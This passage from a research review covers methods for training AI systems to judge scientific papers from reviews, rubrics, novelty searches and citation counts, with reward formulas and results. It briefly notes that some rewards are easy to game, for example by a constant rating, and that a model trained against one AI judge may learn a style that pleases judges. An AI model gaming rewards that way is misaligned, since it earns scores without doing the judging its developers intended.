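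The papers from EMNLP 2025 fit this pattern. Lu compared first drafts with final versions, using a word-level measure of change like the one above. The median change was 0.31 for methods and results sections, but only 0.13 for introductions and conclusions, where authors usually explain why their work matters. Papers with middling to low initial scores changed most in length. The balance may differ in fields where papers depend more on theory and interpretation than on experiments.

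In *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Claude to split the reviews of 8,000 Nature Communications papers into separate comments and rate each one. Comments on presentation were the most common in the first round, and authors usually accepted them. Comments on methods and analysis led to the most work. Comments on novelty were among the most severe and the least constructive, and authors disputed them more often than any other kind.

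A dataset of comments that authors acted on will therefore contain many comments on presentation and methods but relatively few on novelty. Significance gets even less attention. RbtAct sorts comments into experiments, evaluation, reproducibility, novelty, theory, writing and presentation, with no category for whether the result matters. The XtraGPT criteria cover whether a paper's contributions are clear and visible, not whether they are important.

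Treating disputed comments as bad comments, or long reviews as a sign of bad papers, could mislead a model. Jiang and colleagues found that papers with harsher criticism and heavier revision later received more citations. Papers whose authors disputed comments about novelty, concepts, logic or scope also received more citations, but papers whose authors disputed comments about presentation or missing references did not. All of these papers were accepted, and the pattern may exist only because ambitious papers attract tougher reviewers. Even so, a model that treated the "extended" label in FirstPass as a sign of weakness might give some of the most influential papers lower scores. When authors dispute a comment about novelty, the arguments on both sides are probably more useful as training data than the fact that the paper did not change.

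## Learning from the reasons reviewers write, above all about novelty

Revisions contain little about novelty, but reviews contain much more. A developer can use reviews to train a model to write them, or extract the criteria behind them and score new work on each one. Both uses depend on whether the reasons reviewers write down are the actual reasons for their judgements.

### Training a model to write reviews

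Fine-tuning on human reviews can teach a model to sound like a reviewer without teaching it to check a paper. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested several AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with an inserted logical error. CycleReviewer and DeepReview, both trained only by fine-tuning, mentioned the error in 2% and 5% of the papers.

The team's own model, also called ProReviewer, keeps a log as it reads. At each step it opens a section or looks up a table, and records claims from the paper, open questions and notes. In one example, a paper claims in its introduction that its method works across several domains. The model logs the claim, finds that the experiments cover only one domain, and records the gap. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log, so a person can trace each criticism to the passage behind it.

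Fang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights to imitate the steps of a much larger one. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward made up of four parts. The model loses points for invalid steps, such as citing a log entry that doesn't exist, and gains them for including every part of a review. Another AI model scores the review's technical depth and how closely its criticisms refer to the paper. The remaining part rewards agreement with the human reviewers' average rating:

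rating reward = 1 − |model's rating − average human rating| / 9

The 9 is the width of the 1-to-10 rating scale. This term is the only part of the reward that compares the model's review with the human record, and it is easy to score well on. A model that rated every paper 5 would get at least 0.8 whenever the human average was between 3.2 and 6.8.

On 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026, ProReviewer's ratings missed the human average by about one point, for an average rating reward of 0.88. Across the rating reward and four measures of review quality, it averaged 0.57 out of 1, slightly ahead of the best competing system (0.55), which uses a model about 50 times larger. Five experienced reviewers preferred its reviews to those of every competitor on three of the four qualities. Two human checkers traced 120 of its criticisms and praises through the log and found that 84% had accurate support. It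 mentioned only 27% of the inserted errors, though that was more than any other system tested.

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning was that the model produced more complete, correctly formatted reviews. Only 29% of its reviews met that standard after fine-tuning alone, compared with 99% after reinforcement learning. Among the reviews that met it, quality rose by 0.15.

ProReviewer reads only the manuscript, so it does not judge novelty. Fang and colleagues describe a prototype that adds a literature search. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) points out that earlier models trained to review papers also learned without search tools, which limited their ability to judge novelty. It trains its own model to look up related papers as it reviews.

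### Turning reviews into criteria

In *RubricReviewer*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 split the reviews of ICLR submissions from 2024 and 2025 into single judgements and work out the question each one answered. For example, a complaint that all the components of a method had appeared before answers the question of whether the method is new enough. They then merged similar questions into 40 that applied to many papers, in three groups. The table gives some of these, with each one's share of the comments in its group.

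| Group | Criterion | Share of group |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and method | The contribution is new and clearly distinguished from earlier work | 27.0% |
| Idea and method | The design choices are justified | 17.3% |
| Idea and method | The problem is important and well motivated | 5.3% |
| Idea and method | The contribution is significant enough to accept | 1.7% |
| Idea and method | The paper offers insights that are not obvious | 0.6% |
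| Experiments | The evidence supports the main claims | 20.3% |
| Experiments | The comparisons with other methods are fair | 10.5% |
| Presentation | The paper is clear and well organised | 41.7% |

Comments on novelty outnumber comments on the significance of the contribution by about 16 to one, or four to one if the importance of the problem also counts as significance. Reviewers may well consider significance without writing about it separately, and GPT-5.2 may have classified some remarks about significance as comments on novelty. Either way, a model trained on these written reasons will have far more examples of comments on novelty than on significance.

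To review a new paper, RubricReviewer adds some criteria specific to it, partly taken from public reviews of the papers it cites. It then writes a comment for each criterion and turns the comments into a rating and a decision. In symbols:

P(criteria, comments, decision | paper) = P(criteria | paper) × P(comments | criteria, paper) × P(decision | criteria, comments, paper)

The three steps are easier to learn than going straight from paper to review, because reviewers' criteria vary much less between papers than their comments do. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each step in turn and used GPT-5.2 to search the literature and supply first drafts.

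On 200 papers, the system covered 80.5% of the criteria that human reviewers had used, compared with 45.7% for the best competitor. The comparison favors the system because it applied 54 criteria per paper, while the competitor applied 13, and the score did not penalize extra criteria. Coverage fell to 25.1% without the 40 general questions.

The system reached the same verdict as the human reviewers on 61.4% of their criteria, but its reasons also overlapped with theirs on only 38.4%. So in more than a third of the cases where it agreed with them, its reasons were different. The criteria helped, since the same model agreed on only 40.3% when it wrote reviews without them.

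The system also matched 71.0% of the conference's decisions, against 66.5% for the next best. The difference is nine papers out of 200, which could be luck. AI Scientist, one of the systems at 66.5%, missed the human ratings by two points on average, so matching 66.5% of the decisions may not take much judgement.

Criteria can also be narrower. *ReviewGrounder* (2026) turns each paper's human reviews into a checklist that can be verified against the paper. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns criteria from experts' margin comments on drafts. Its examples for research proposals include overly broad questions and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. Such criteria would help an author write a clear proposal, but they would be little help in deciding which clear proposals are worth funding.

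### Weighing several reviews

Metag, a dataset by Sundar and colleagues, is meant to help train models to weigh several reviews, as an area chair does. But it covers a smaller task, checking whether authors made the changes they promised. Each of its 349 items contains a reviewer's concern, the authors' reply and the edits that carried out the promise.

Those edits are hard to find because the two versions of a paper typically differ in more than 900 places, of which about seven are relevant to a given concern. Two people marked the relevant edits for each concern, and Metag keeps only those that both chose. The two chose exactly the same set 37% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best among the models on the test items. It found 54% of the relevant edits, but only 27% of the edits it picked were relevant. After fine-tuning on the 248 training items, Gemma 3, a smaller model, did slightly worse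 than a simple search for matching words, so the dataset is probably more useful for testing than for training.

Metag includes only accepted papers and doesn't record how much each concern counted towards the decision. Wu and colleagues list three datasets that come closer to recording this, MRED, PEERSUM and ORSUM, which pair a paper's reviews with the area chair's summary. A model trained on them would learn which objections chairs tend to repeat, which is a reasonable but imperfect guide to what counted. One NeurIPS chair recommended accepting two papers in their summaries, and the conference then rejected both.

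### When the stated reason is not the real one

Suppose a reviewer finds the ward-lighting result dull. "Dull" is hard to defend in a review, so the reviewer writes that the study had too few patients. A model trained on this review learns that the paper needed more patients. If another team then repeats the study with ten times as many and again finds a difference of twenty minutes, the model will rate the new paper favourably, but the reviewer will still find the result dull. The reviewer may have been sincere, because people often form an overall impression first and look for reasons afterwards, and they may not know what caused the impression.

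Novelty ratings seem to have this problem. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate each paper's "technical" and "empirical" novelty and significance. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each scale, using only papers whose reviewers agreed. A paper's group matched the accept-or-reject decision 93.5% of the time on the technical scale and 97.0% on the empirical scale. By itself this proves little, since a lack of novelty is a proper reason to reject a paper, and the form combined novelty with significance.

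Liu and Zhai also tested RAG-Novelty, an automated system that rates a paper using summaries of related work. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. When they gave it the summaries for a different, randomly chosen paper instead, the correlation was 0.68. The system could evidently predict the reviewers' ratings from the title and abstract, without comparing the paper with earlier work. Its language model may have learned some of the literature in training, but that is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the system also failed to detect when the earlier papers included an exact copy of the one it was rating. The reviewers' novelty ratings probably reflect how good a paper seems overall as well as how new it is.

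A deeper objection is that reviewers could not write down their real standards even if they tried. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins found a scientific example in the 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and none succeeded from published descriptions alone.

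Michèle Lamont, another sociologist, interviewed members of panels that award grants and fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. In *How Professors Think* (2009), she describes panellists who agree that originality and significance matter but mean different things by those words, depending on their discipline. They work out how to use these criteria by discussing particular applications. If Polanyi, Collins and Lamont are right, a criterion such as "the contribution is new" is of little use to anyone who doesn't already know what counts as new in the field.

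*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this view. The average human reviewer agreed with ICLR's decision on 83.9% of papers, yet an AI judge rated the text of average human reviews far below that of most AI-written ones. Reviewers may know more than they write. However, the judge may simply prefer longer, tidier reviews, and the human reviewers had an advantage in predicting ICLR's decisions because their own ratings helped determine them.

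One argument for training on decisions is that some knowledge is tacit. Software learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs rather than written descriptions, and a judge model might likewise learn a standard that nobody has put into words. The experiment on management papers, in which written reasoning lowered accuracy, also supports training on decisions.

The best reply is that people can inspect explicit criteria and correct them. Anyone who reads the 40 questions in RubricReviewer can see that significance gets little attention, and can add questions about it. A historian can delete the question about comparisons with other methods. If a model trained only on decisions had learned to give lower scores to papers with unusual methods, people could not tell from the scores alone.

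Explicit criteria also let a developer look for pretexts. The developer could have a model answer each question for thousands of papers, then measure how well the answers predict the decisions. If reviewers often complain about sample size but the complaint hardly affects acceptance, it is probably minor or a pretext for another objection. This evidence is only suggestive, because faults tend to occur together, and the method cannot uncover a standard that nobody has written down. A laboratory could reasonably use both kinds of model and have a person read the papers on which they disagree.

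### Checking novelty against earlier papers

Novelty is a good case for testing the reasons reviewers write, because "this has been done before" is partly a factual claim. If it is true, someone should be able to find the earlier paper.

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to do this automatically. A language model first extracts the submission's main task and up to three contributions it claims. For each of these, it writes a search query and two rewordings, since different fields may use different names for the same idea. The system then discards weak matches, duplicates and anything published after the submission, and keeps the most relevant papers, up to 50 for the main task and ten for each contribution. In one example, a paper on AgentGym-RL, a framework for training AI agents on long tasks, 12 queries returned 2,328 results, which the system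 narrowed to 73 papers.

Next, the model compares the submission with the full text of each candidate and decides whether the earlier paper can refute a claim of novelty, cannot refute it, or leaves the matter unclear. One candidate paper compared with AgentGym-RL also trained agents on long tasks, but in a single software environment, whereas AgentGym-RL covers several. The verdict was "cannot refute". To reach the verdict "can refute", the model must quote the overlapping passages from both papers. A separate program checks that the quotations appear in the papers and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if they don't.

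This rule protects authors from invented evidence but misses some real overlaps. Other steps can also fail. If extracting the claim, finding the earlier paper and recognising the overlap each worked 90% of the time, the system would miss 27% of the claims that someone had already published (1 − 0.9³). It also cannot read figures and handles equations badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that "cannot refute" means only that the system found no conflicting paper. They had run it on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions but had not yet compared its verdicts with experts' verdicts.

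The system also leaves out purely experimental results when it lists contributions. That suits machine learning, where many papers introduce a method, but the ward-lighting paper's main claim to novelty is a measurement. A version for medicine would need to define contributions differently.

Software already detects copying well. Liu and Zhai tested two text-similarity measures of novelty and found that adding a copy or paraphrase of a paper to the earlier literature almost always lowered the paper's score. Real research more often overlaps with earlier work piecemeal, and the measures detected this much less reliably. When Liu and Zhai scattered a quarter of a paper's claims across several earlier papers, its score fell only 66% of the time on one measure and 53% on the other, not much better than guessing.

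Even after a thorough search, someone has to decide how much an idea must differ from earlier work to count as new. In *rTaste* (2026), two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, searched the literature and judged the novelty of 415 proposed experiments. Claude called 387 of them distinct from existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol called only 298 distinct. They agreed on about 77%, compared with 69% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.27). They hardly ever called an experiment equivalent to earlier work, so nearly all their disagreement was about whether it was a close variant or distinct. *NoveltyScope* (2026) has models argue for both a lower and a higher score before settling on one, which at least shows a human reader what the choice depends on.

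### How well the verdicts match reviewers' verdicts

In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) compared a similar system with human reviewers. They first read what reviewers had written about the novelty of 182 ICLR 2025 submissions. They found that good reviewers checked the authors' account of earlier work for themselves and separated new ideas from improvements in implementation. The team wrote these habits into the instructions for their system, which uses GPT-4.1.

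The system collects the papers that each submission cites and searches for others that the submission should have cited. It ranks them all by similarity and keeps the top 20. It extracts the problem, methods, data, results, evaluation and claims of novelty from each paper's title, abstract and introduction, and uses these to build an overview of the area. It then compares the submission's claims with the overview and writes a paragraph like one from a review.

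The table compares the paragraphs with human reviewers' assessments of the same papers. The last two columns give the shares of paragraphs that were more positive and more negative than the human assessment.

| Compared with a human reviewer | Similar reasoning | Same conclusion | More positive | More negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 65.1% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Afzal and colleagues' system | 86.5% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
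| DeepReviewer | 50.6% | 51.5% | 21.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenReviewer | 42.4% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 15.3% |

The system agreed with reviewers more often than reviewers agreed with each other. One likely reason, which Afzal and colleagues suggest, is that the system covers every aspect of novelty, so it usually addresses whichever aspect a reviewer chose to discuss.

There are also reasons to discount the result. The team tested the system on the same 182 papers that had shaped its instructions, and most of the gain came from those instructions. With a basic prompt, the system reached the reviewers' conclusion 24.7% of the time, and the new instructions alone raised this to 71.5%. They are general enough that they would probably help with other papers too, but perhaps by less. Another reason is that GPT-4.1 wrote the assessments, rewrote the human comments into the reference texts and judged how well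 the two matched, so a shared style could have raised the scores.

As a partial check, three doctoral students compared pairs of assessments without using GPT-4.1. They preferred the system's assessment to the human one in 36% of comparisons and called 41% ties, so its paragraphs are at least respectable. Its leniency is a bigger problem, because it was more positive than the human reviewer five times as often as it was more negative. A laboratory that used it to screen ideas would let through many that a reviewer would not consider new.

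Language models are evidently better at sounding right about novelty than at being right. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested several models on 1,381 research ideas and found that their explanations closely resembled the experts', but their verdicts often differed. Some of that gap may come from the labels, which are based on the same ICLR novelty ratings that Liu and Zhai criticise. *PRISM* (2026) scores reviews by whether the literature supports what they claim about novelty. One AI reviewer, SEA, scored higher than human reviewers at all three conferences tested. But a review can describe earlier work accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and *PRISM* cautions that the score does not show that AI can certify novelty.

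Sahu and colleagues reach a similar view from a broader test. They gave AI reviewers different outlooks, such as a "theorist" who cares about formal argument and an "empiricist" who cares about experiments, and had another model combine their reviews. The combined reviews matched the decisions on 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, compared with 55% for rejecting everything. They found the AI reviewers strong at checking facts and covering the literature but weak at assessing new methods and theoretical contributions, though they do not report accuracy separately for these tasks. Adding a summary of related papers improved the predictions of the theorist and the empiricist but slightly worsened those of a third reviewer, who focused on clarity, so the reviewers lacked more than access to the literature.

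### Whether reviewers reward novelty

Recognising novelty is one matter, and liking it is another. The two best-known studies of reviewers' attitude to novelty disagree.

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition in medical research and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. They measured novelty by how far a proposal combined subject keywords that had not appeared together before. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. Because assignment was random, the novel proposals did not score lower from being sent to harsher reviewers. Those proposals could still have been weaker on average, although Boudreau and colleagues think the reviewers had trouble evaluating unfamiliar ideas.

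Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, found the opposite in 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, two in biology and 47 in physics. They measured novelty by whether a paper cites journals that other papers rarely cite together. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. The most conventional fifth, judged by their typical combination of references, had a larger advantage of 16.3 points. A paper can be both novel and conventional by these measures if it has some unusual combinations but draws mostly on familiar ones. Editors also favoured novel papers among those with the same reviewer recommendations.

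The studies used different measures in different fields, but the most important difference is probably timing. A grant reviewer reads about an unusual project before anyone knows if it will work, and may mark it down for the risk. A journal editor reads about it afterwards, and rarely sees the unusual projects that failed. Authors may also send their unusual papers to a journal like *Cell* only when the results are strong. Reviewers could therefore dislike novel proposals and like novel papers without contradicting themselves.

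A model trained on the grant scores would learn to mark down unusual proposals. One trained on the journals' decisions would learn to favour new combinations of ideas on a familiar base, though it would miss the editors' extra preference for novelty if it learned only from the reviewers' recommendations. A laboratory deciding which experiments to run needs judgements made before the work is done. The grant scores meet that need but include the penalty for unusual proposals. Journal decisions are more favourable to novelty, but editors make them after the work is done.

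A reviewer who is uneasy about an unusual proposal is more likely to call it infeasible than too novel, so criteria extracted from grant reviews could penalize novelty without mentioning it. A developer can test for this by measuring each proposal's novelty separately, from its keywords or references, and checking whether the model's scores fall as novelty rises among proposals that experts consider equally feasible.

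## Significance: adding what happened after the decision

A reviewer who doubts a paper's novelty can search for earlier work, but most of the evidence about its significance doesn't exist yet. Suppose a reviewer gives the ward-lighting study two out of ten for significance. Five years later, another team finds that the same dimmed lights halve the number of elderly patients who become confused at night. Hospitals then install dimmers, using the original paper as their guide. The score now looks too low, though it was reasonable at the time.

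Significance also depends on what people value, and waiting to see what happens after the decision will not settle a disagreement about that. In a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, twenty minutes per patient adds up to 139 days in bed. That might matter a great deal to the manager, but a sleep researcher might not care unless the result explained something about sleep.

Later outcomes show what other people did with the research, so a developer can use them to correct or replace editorial labels. The usual outcome is citation count, which is easy to look up for most published papers.

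### Training a judge on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, replaced editorial labels entirely with citation counts. They took 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024, paired papers from the same subcategory and about the same date, and labelled the one with more citations as preferred. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least eight, and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 30 and 22 citations does not qualify, because eight is less than 30% of 30. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

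Their judge model, Scientific Judge, reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It earns 1 point if it picks the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and training compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If six of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.75. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 0.6, and each wrong one about −1.7. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair. This method is called group relative policy optimisation.

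In one example, the model correctly ranked a paper about an optimisation algorithm above one about generating training data. The reason it gave was that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer, because methods of generating data change often. That is a sensible argument about how many people will use a paper, but it has little to do with how well the researchers did the work.

The table shows the results for the larger of the two main models, which has 30 billion weights.

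| Which paper has more or higher | Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (main test) | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The team counted an answer as right only if the model chose the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The pairs in the main test were easier than those in training, because the two papers' citation counts had to differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count.

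GPT-5.4, a commercial model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained model got 11 more pairs right out of 1,000, a difference that could be luck. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), while the trained model did better in physics (81.2% against 77.4%), the source of most of its training pairs. In practice, training on citations let a fairly small open model match a leading commercial one.

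The models' earlier training data might have included writing about famous papers. Tong and colleagues checked for this with 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the underlying model's release. Accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory cannot explain the improvement. But these papers were less than a year old when the team counted their citations in July 2026, so the test measures early attention, which may be a poor guide to significance over ten years.

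### What else could explain the accuracy

A model could predict citations by recognising well-known research groups or popular topics. Tong and colleagues tested this with 541 pairs of papers, each pair linked to the same computer science professor and from the same subcategory and quarter. In another 245 pairs, the two papers had similar topics, as measured by a program that compares the meaning of texts. Training improved both main models' accuracy on these tests by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The team's reputation and the broad topic therefore explain at most part of what the model learned. Narrower fashions could still matter, since two papers can be similar overall when only one uses the year's most popular method.

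The result on ICLR review scores is particularly relevant to editorial records. Because the model had trained only on citations, the result suggests that reviewers and later readers respond to some of the same qualities. However, the test used only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers by average rating, after removing papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence. The typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The 88.5% shows that the model can distinguish ICLR's best-rated papers from its worst-rated ones. It would surely do less well on papers near the acceptance threshold.

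Tong and colleagues also trained a version on computer science alone. Its accuracy on the main test rose from 69.7% to 76.4%, and it also improved in mathematics and physics. But models trained on management journals did poorly in other fields. One reason may be that those models had to learn how a field ranks its journals, whereas a broadly useful method tends to attract citations in any field.

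Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also object that the two papers in a pair usually pursue different goals, so the model may be comparing the popularity of the goals or the way the abstracts describe their results. An abstract that announces a large improvement will probably attract more citations than one that announces a small one, but someone choosing between projects has no results to read.

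For their own data, Kale and colleagues had a language model extract each paper's research goal and idea, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from less than about a third of a citation to 40 or more. A small model trained on 34,973 examples chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without this training and about 20% for guessing. It was within one class of the right answer 90.6% of the time. This is better evidence about judgement before results, but it only partly answers their objection. Each goal in the data comes with one idea, from the same paper, so the model could still do well by learning which goals are popular. Testing it on the goals alone would show how much the ideas add.

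### Using the judge to train a model that proposes ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of their judge, with four billion parameters, to train a second model, Scientific Thinker. This model takes the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a proposed follow-up study.

For each paper, the model writes eight proposals. The judge compares every proposal with the other seven, making 28 comparisons in all. A proposal's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five others gets 5/7, or 0.71. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, so the best of eight bad proposals gets as much as the best of eight good ones. This still works for training, because the reward only has to indicate which direction is better.

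The team had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which of two proposals would have more impact. The larger trained model beat its untrained version for 81.5% of 200 papers and 83.0% of 200 more recent ones. In a control experiment where an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the resulting model still beat its untrained version 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from training with any reasonable judge, and training the judge on citations added 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

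Nobody carried out the proposed studies. The three voting models had picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of test pairs, but those were real papers whose abstracts often reported results, which proposals don't have. A model trained against one AI judge may also learn a style that other AI judges like. The trained model's proposals beat those of the same three commercial models 54.2% of the time on average, and those models again voted on the winners. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential, and suggest carrying out some of them.

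Kale and colleagues compared their model's ideas with the idea from a real paper that had the same goal, which at least provides a fixed reference. The share of ideas judged impactful by majority vote rose from 30.7% to 51.7% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the ideas in real papers lowered the share to 26.6%, probably because many real papers attract few citations.

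### Adding citations to human reviews

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, kept the editorial record and used citations to correct it. They first fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on the reviews and ratings of 16,861 submissions to machine-learning conferences. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,567 accepted papers. The model writes a review that ends with a rating from 1 to 10, and the reward depends on how close the rating is to a target based on citations:

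target = citations / 5, up to a maximum of 10

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target|, plus 4 if the paper has over 150 citations and the rating is at least 7

A paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 6 earns 10 points and a rating of 8 earns 6.4. The formula doesn't adjust for a paper's age. A 2019 paper with 50 citations has a target of 10, while an equally good 2025 paper that has only had time to collect 10 citations has a target of 2. The model could therefore learn to rate older topics higher. Rasool and colleagues trained another version with citations adjusted for field and year, and it was slightly better at predicting adjusted citations.

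They tested the model on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. None of these papers appeared in training. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Ratings compared with later citations | 1,000 most cited of the rejected papers | 218 rejected papers first public after June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
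| Human reviewers | 0.492 | 0.392 |
| Model trained on reviews only | 0.681 | 0.601 |
| ReviewGuard (reviews, then citations) | 0.776 | 0.651 |

The middle row may be the most important for anyone with access to editorial records. A model trained only on reviews predicted citations better than human ratings of the same papers did. One would expect this if training averages out the quirks of individual reviewers, and it suggests that reviews contain more information about significance than the ratings on any one paper reveal. But predicting citations better than reviewers is not very hard, since a simple program that used the year, conference, topic, abstract and authors' earlier records reached 0.53.

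The exact numbers deserve some caution. The best correlation, 0.776, is for papers chosen because they were later highly cited, and it drops to 0.612 for all 2,365 papers. The team also reports 0.79 for a random fifth of the same 2,365, which is hard to reconcile with 0.612. The correlation also fell from 0.776 to 0.693 when the model wrote eight reviews per paper during training instead of four. That is almost as low as with no citation training, so some of the improvement may have come from a lucky choice of settings.

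Predicting a ranking is also easier than finding neglected papers. ReviewGuard gave a rating of 7 or more to 20 of the 211 rejected papers with at least 29 citations. Human reviewers had rated only three that highly, but ReviewGuard also gives higher ratings in general. In a separate group of 91 rejected papers, three of its top nine were highly cited, compared with about two expected from a random pick of nine.

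Using citations did not make the reviews more accurate either. Three researchers compared reviews of 40 papers. They preferred ReviewGuard's reviews to those of the model trained only on human reviews, by 52% to 31%, but rated ReviewGuard's slightly lower for factual accuracy (3.84 against 3.92 out of 5). Rasool and colleagues recommend the score only as an optional flag for editors. They warn that if editors used low scores to hold papers back, those papers would be less visible and get fewer citations, which would make the predictions come true.

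### Citations or editorial decisions

Citations have a great advantage over editorial decisions because they come from many people over a long time. A paper that three reviewers misjudged can still be widely cited later. But an editor decides within months, while a reliable citation count takes years, and by then the field may have moved on to other questions. Training on old papers therefore gives a developer better labels for questions that may be outdated, while the citation counts of recent papers reflect early attention rather than lasting influence.

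Some work also gets recognition late. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas until 1900. In a less extreme case, one paper might collect 40 citations in its first two years and then none, while another collects five in two years and 300 over the next ten. Comparing their citations after two years would wrongly favour the first paper. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can be expected to receive, with no time limit, but their labels count only the citations received so far. They suggest modelling how citations build up over time, which might identify some papers that start slowly.

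Fashion causes errors in the other direction, because a modest paper on a crowded topic can get more citations than an excellent one on a topic with 50 specialists. Applied and benchmark papers also usually get more citations than theoretical papers of comparable quality, as Rasool and colleagues note. Researchers usually cite a benchmark when they report a score on it, so useful benchmarks collect citations quickly. ICLR's reviewers gave MMBench, a test for AI models that work with images and text, an average of 5.25 before rejecting it. ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, and it has since received 1,618 citations. A laboratory that chose projects by predicted citations would probably build too many benchmarks.

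A paper's venue also attracts citations, so citation labels are not independent of the editors' decisions. If a famous journal accepts the weaker of two papers, more people will see that paper and cite it, and the citations will seem to confirm the decision. None of Tong and colleagues' controls compares papers from the same journal or conference. Gong and colleagues object to citation labels partly for this reason, and also because reviewers cannot see future citations when they decide. But Gong and colleagues' own labels are journal tiers, which depend entirely on the venue.

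Citation counts are also missing for many rejected papers, the ones for which editorial records are most useful. Rasool and colleagues could match only 23% of 10,253 rejected papers to a later publication. Some of the others probably appeared under new titles, but many may never have been published. A developer cannot treat those papers as insignificant just because they have no citation count.

Combining the two kinds of label could give a more reliable label than either alone. Suppose that, for a typical pair of papers, the editorial decision favours the more significant one 85% of the time and citations do so 80% of the time, with independent errors. The two labels would agree on 71% of pairs (0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20), and when they agreed they would be right about 96% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because the venue's effect on citations makes the two labels share some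 errors. Training only on pairs where the labels agree would also remove the papers that reviewers most undervalued, which are a main reason for adding citations. It might be better to ask experts about a few hundred of the pairs where the labels disagree.

Other outcomes avoid some of the problems with citations. *SciImpact* (2026) trains small models to predict seven kinds of impact, including awards, patents, media attention and the use of code and datasets, and the models did much better after training. For the ward-lighting study, the most relevant outcome would be whether hospitals changed their lights. Each outcome reflects a different view of what makes research significant, so choosing one is partly a value judgement. Expert judgements made after publication also capture something different from citations. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, showing a model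 similar articles as examples improved its agreement with experts but did not consistently improve its agreement with citation measures.

### Reasoning first or answering directly

Scientific Judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning improved it considerably. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar method on publication tiers, it did much worse than fine-tuning a model to give the tier directly. Direct fine-tuning also used far less compute. It took about one hour on one GPU for their smallest model, while reinforcement learning on a model of the same size took most of a week on eight.

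A third study supports answering directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) gave models a research goal and descriptions of two ideas for reaching it, with the results removed, and asked which idea had scored higher on a standard benchmark. Direct fine-tuning reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for reinforcement learning with written reasoning and 61.1% for GPT-5 without training on the task.

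| | Tong and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Mule and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Citations | Journal tier | Benchmark score |
| Task | Choose one of two papers | Choose one of four tiers | Choose one of two ideas |
| Text | Titles, abstracts and dates | Pitch of 120–150 words | Goal and two descriptions |
| Training examples | 720,341 | 4,479 | 10,619 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 120 | 869 |
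| Accuracy, answering directly | Not reported | 55.0–59.2% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy, reasoning first | 82.7% | 40.3% | 71.4% |

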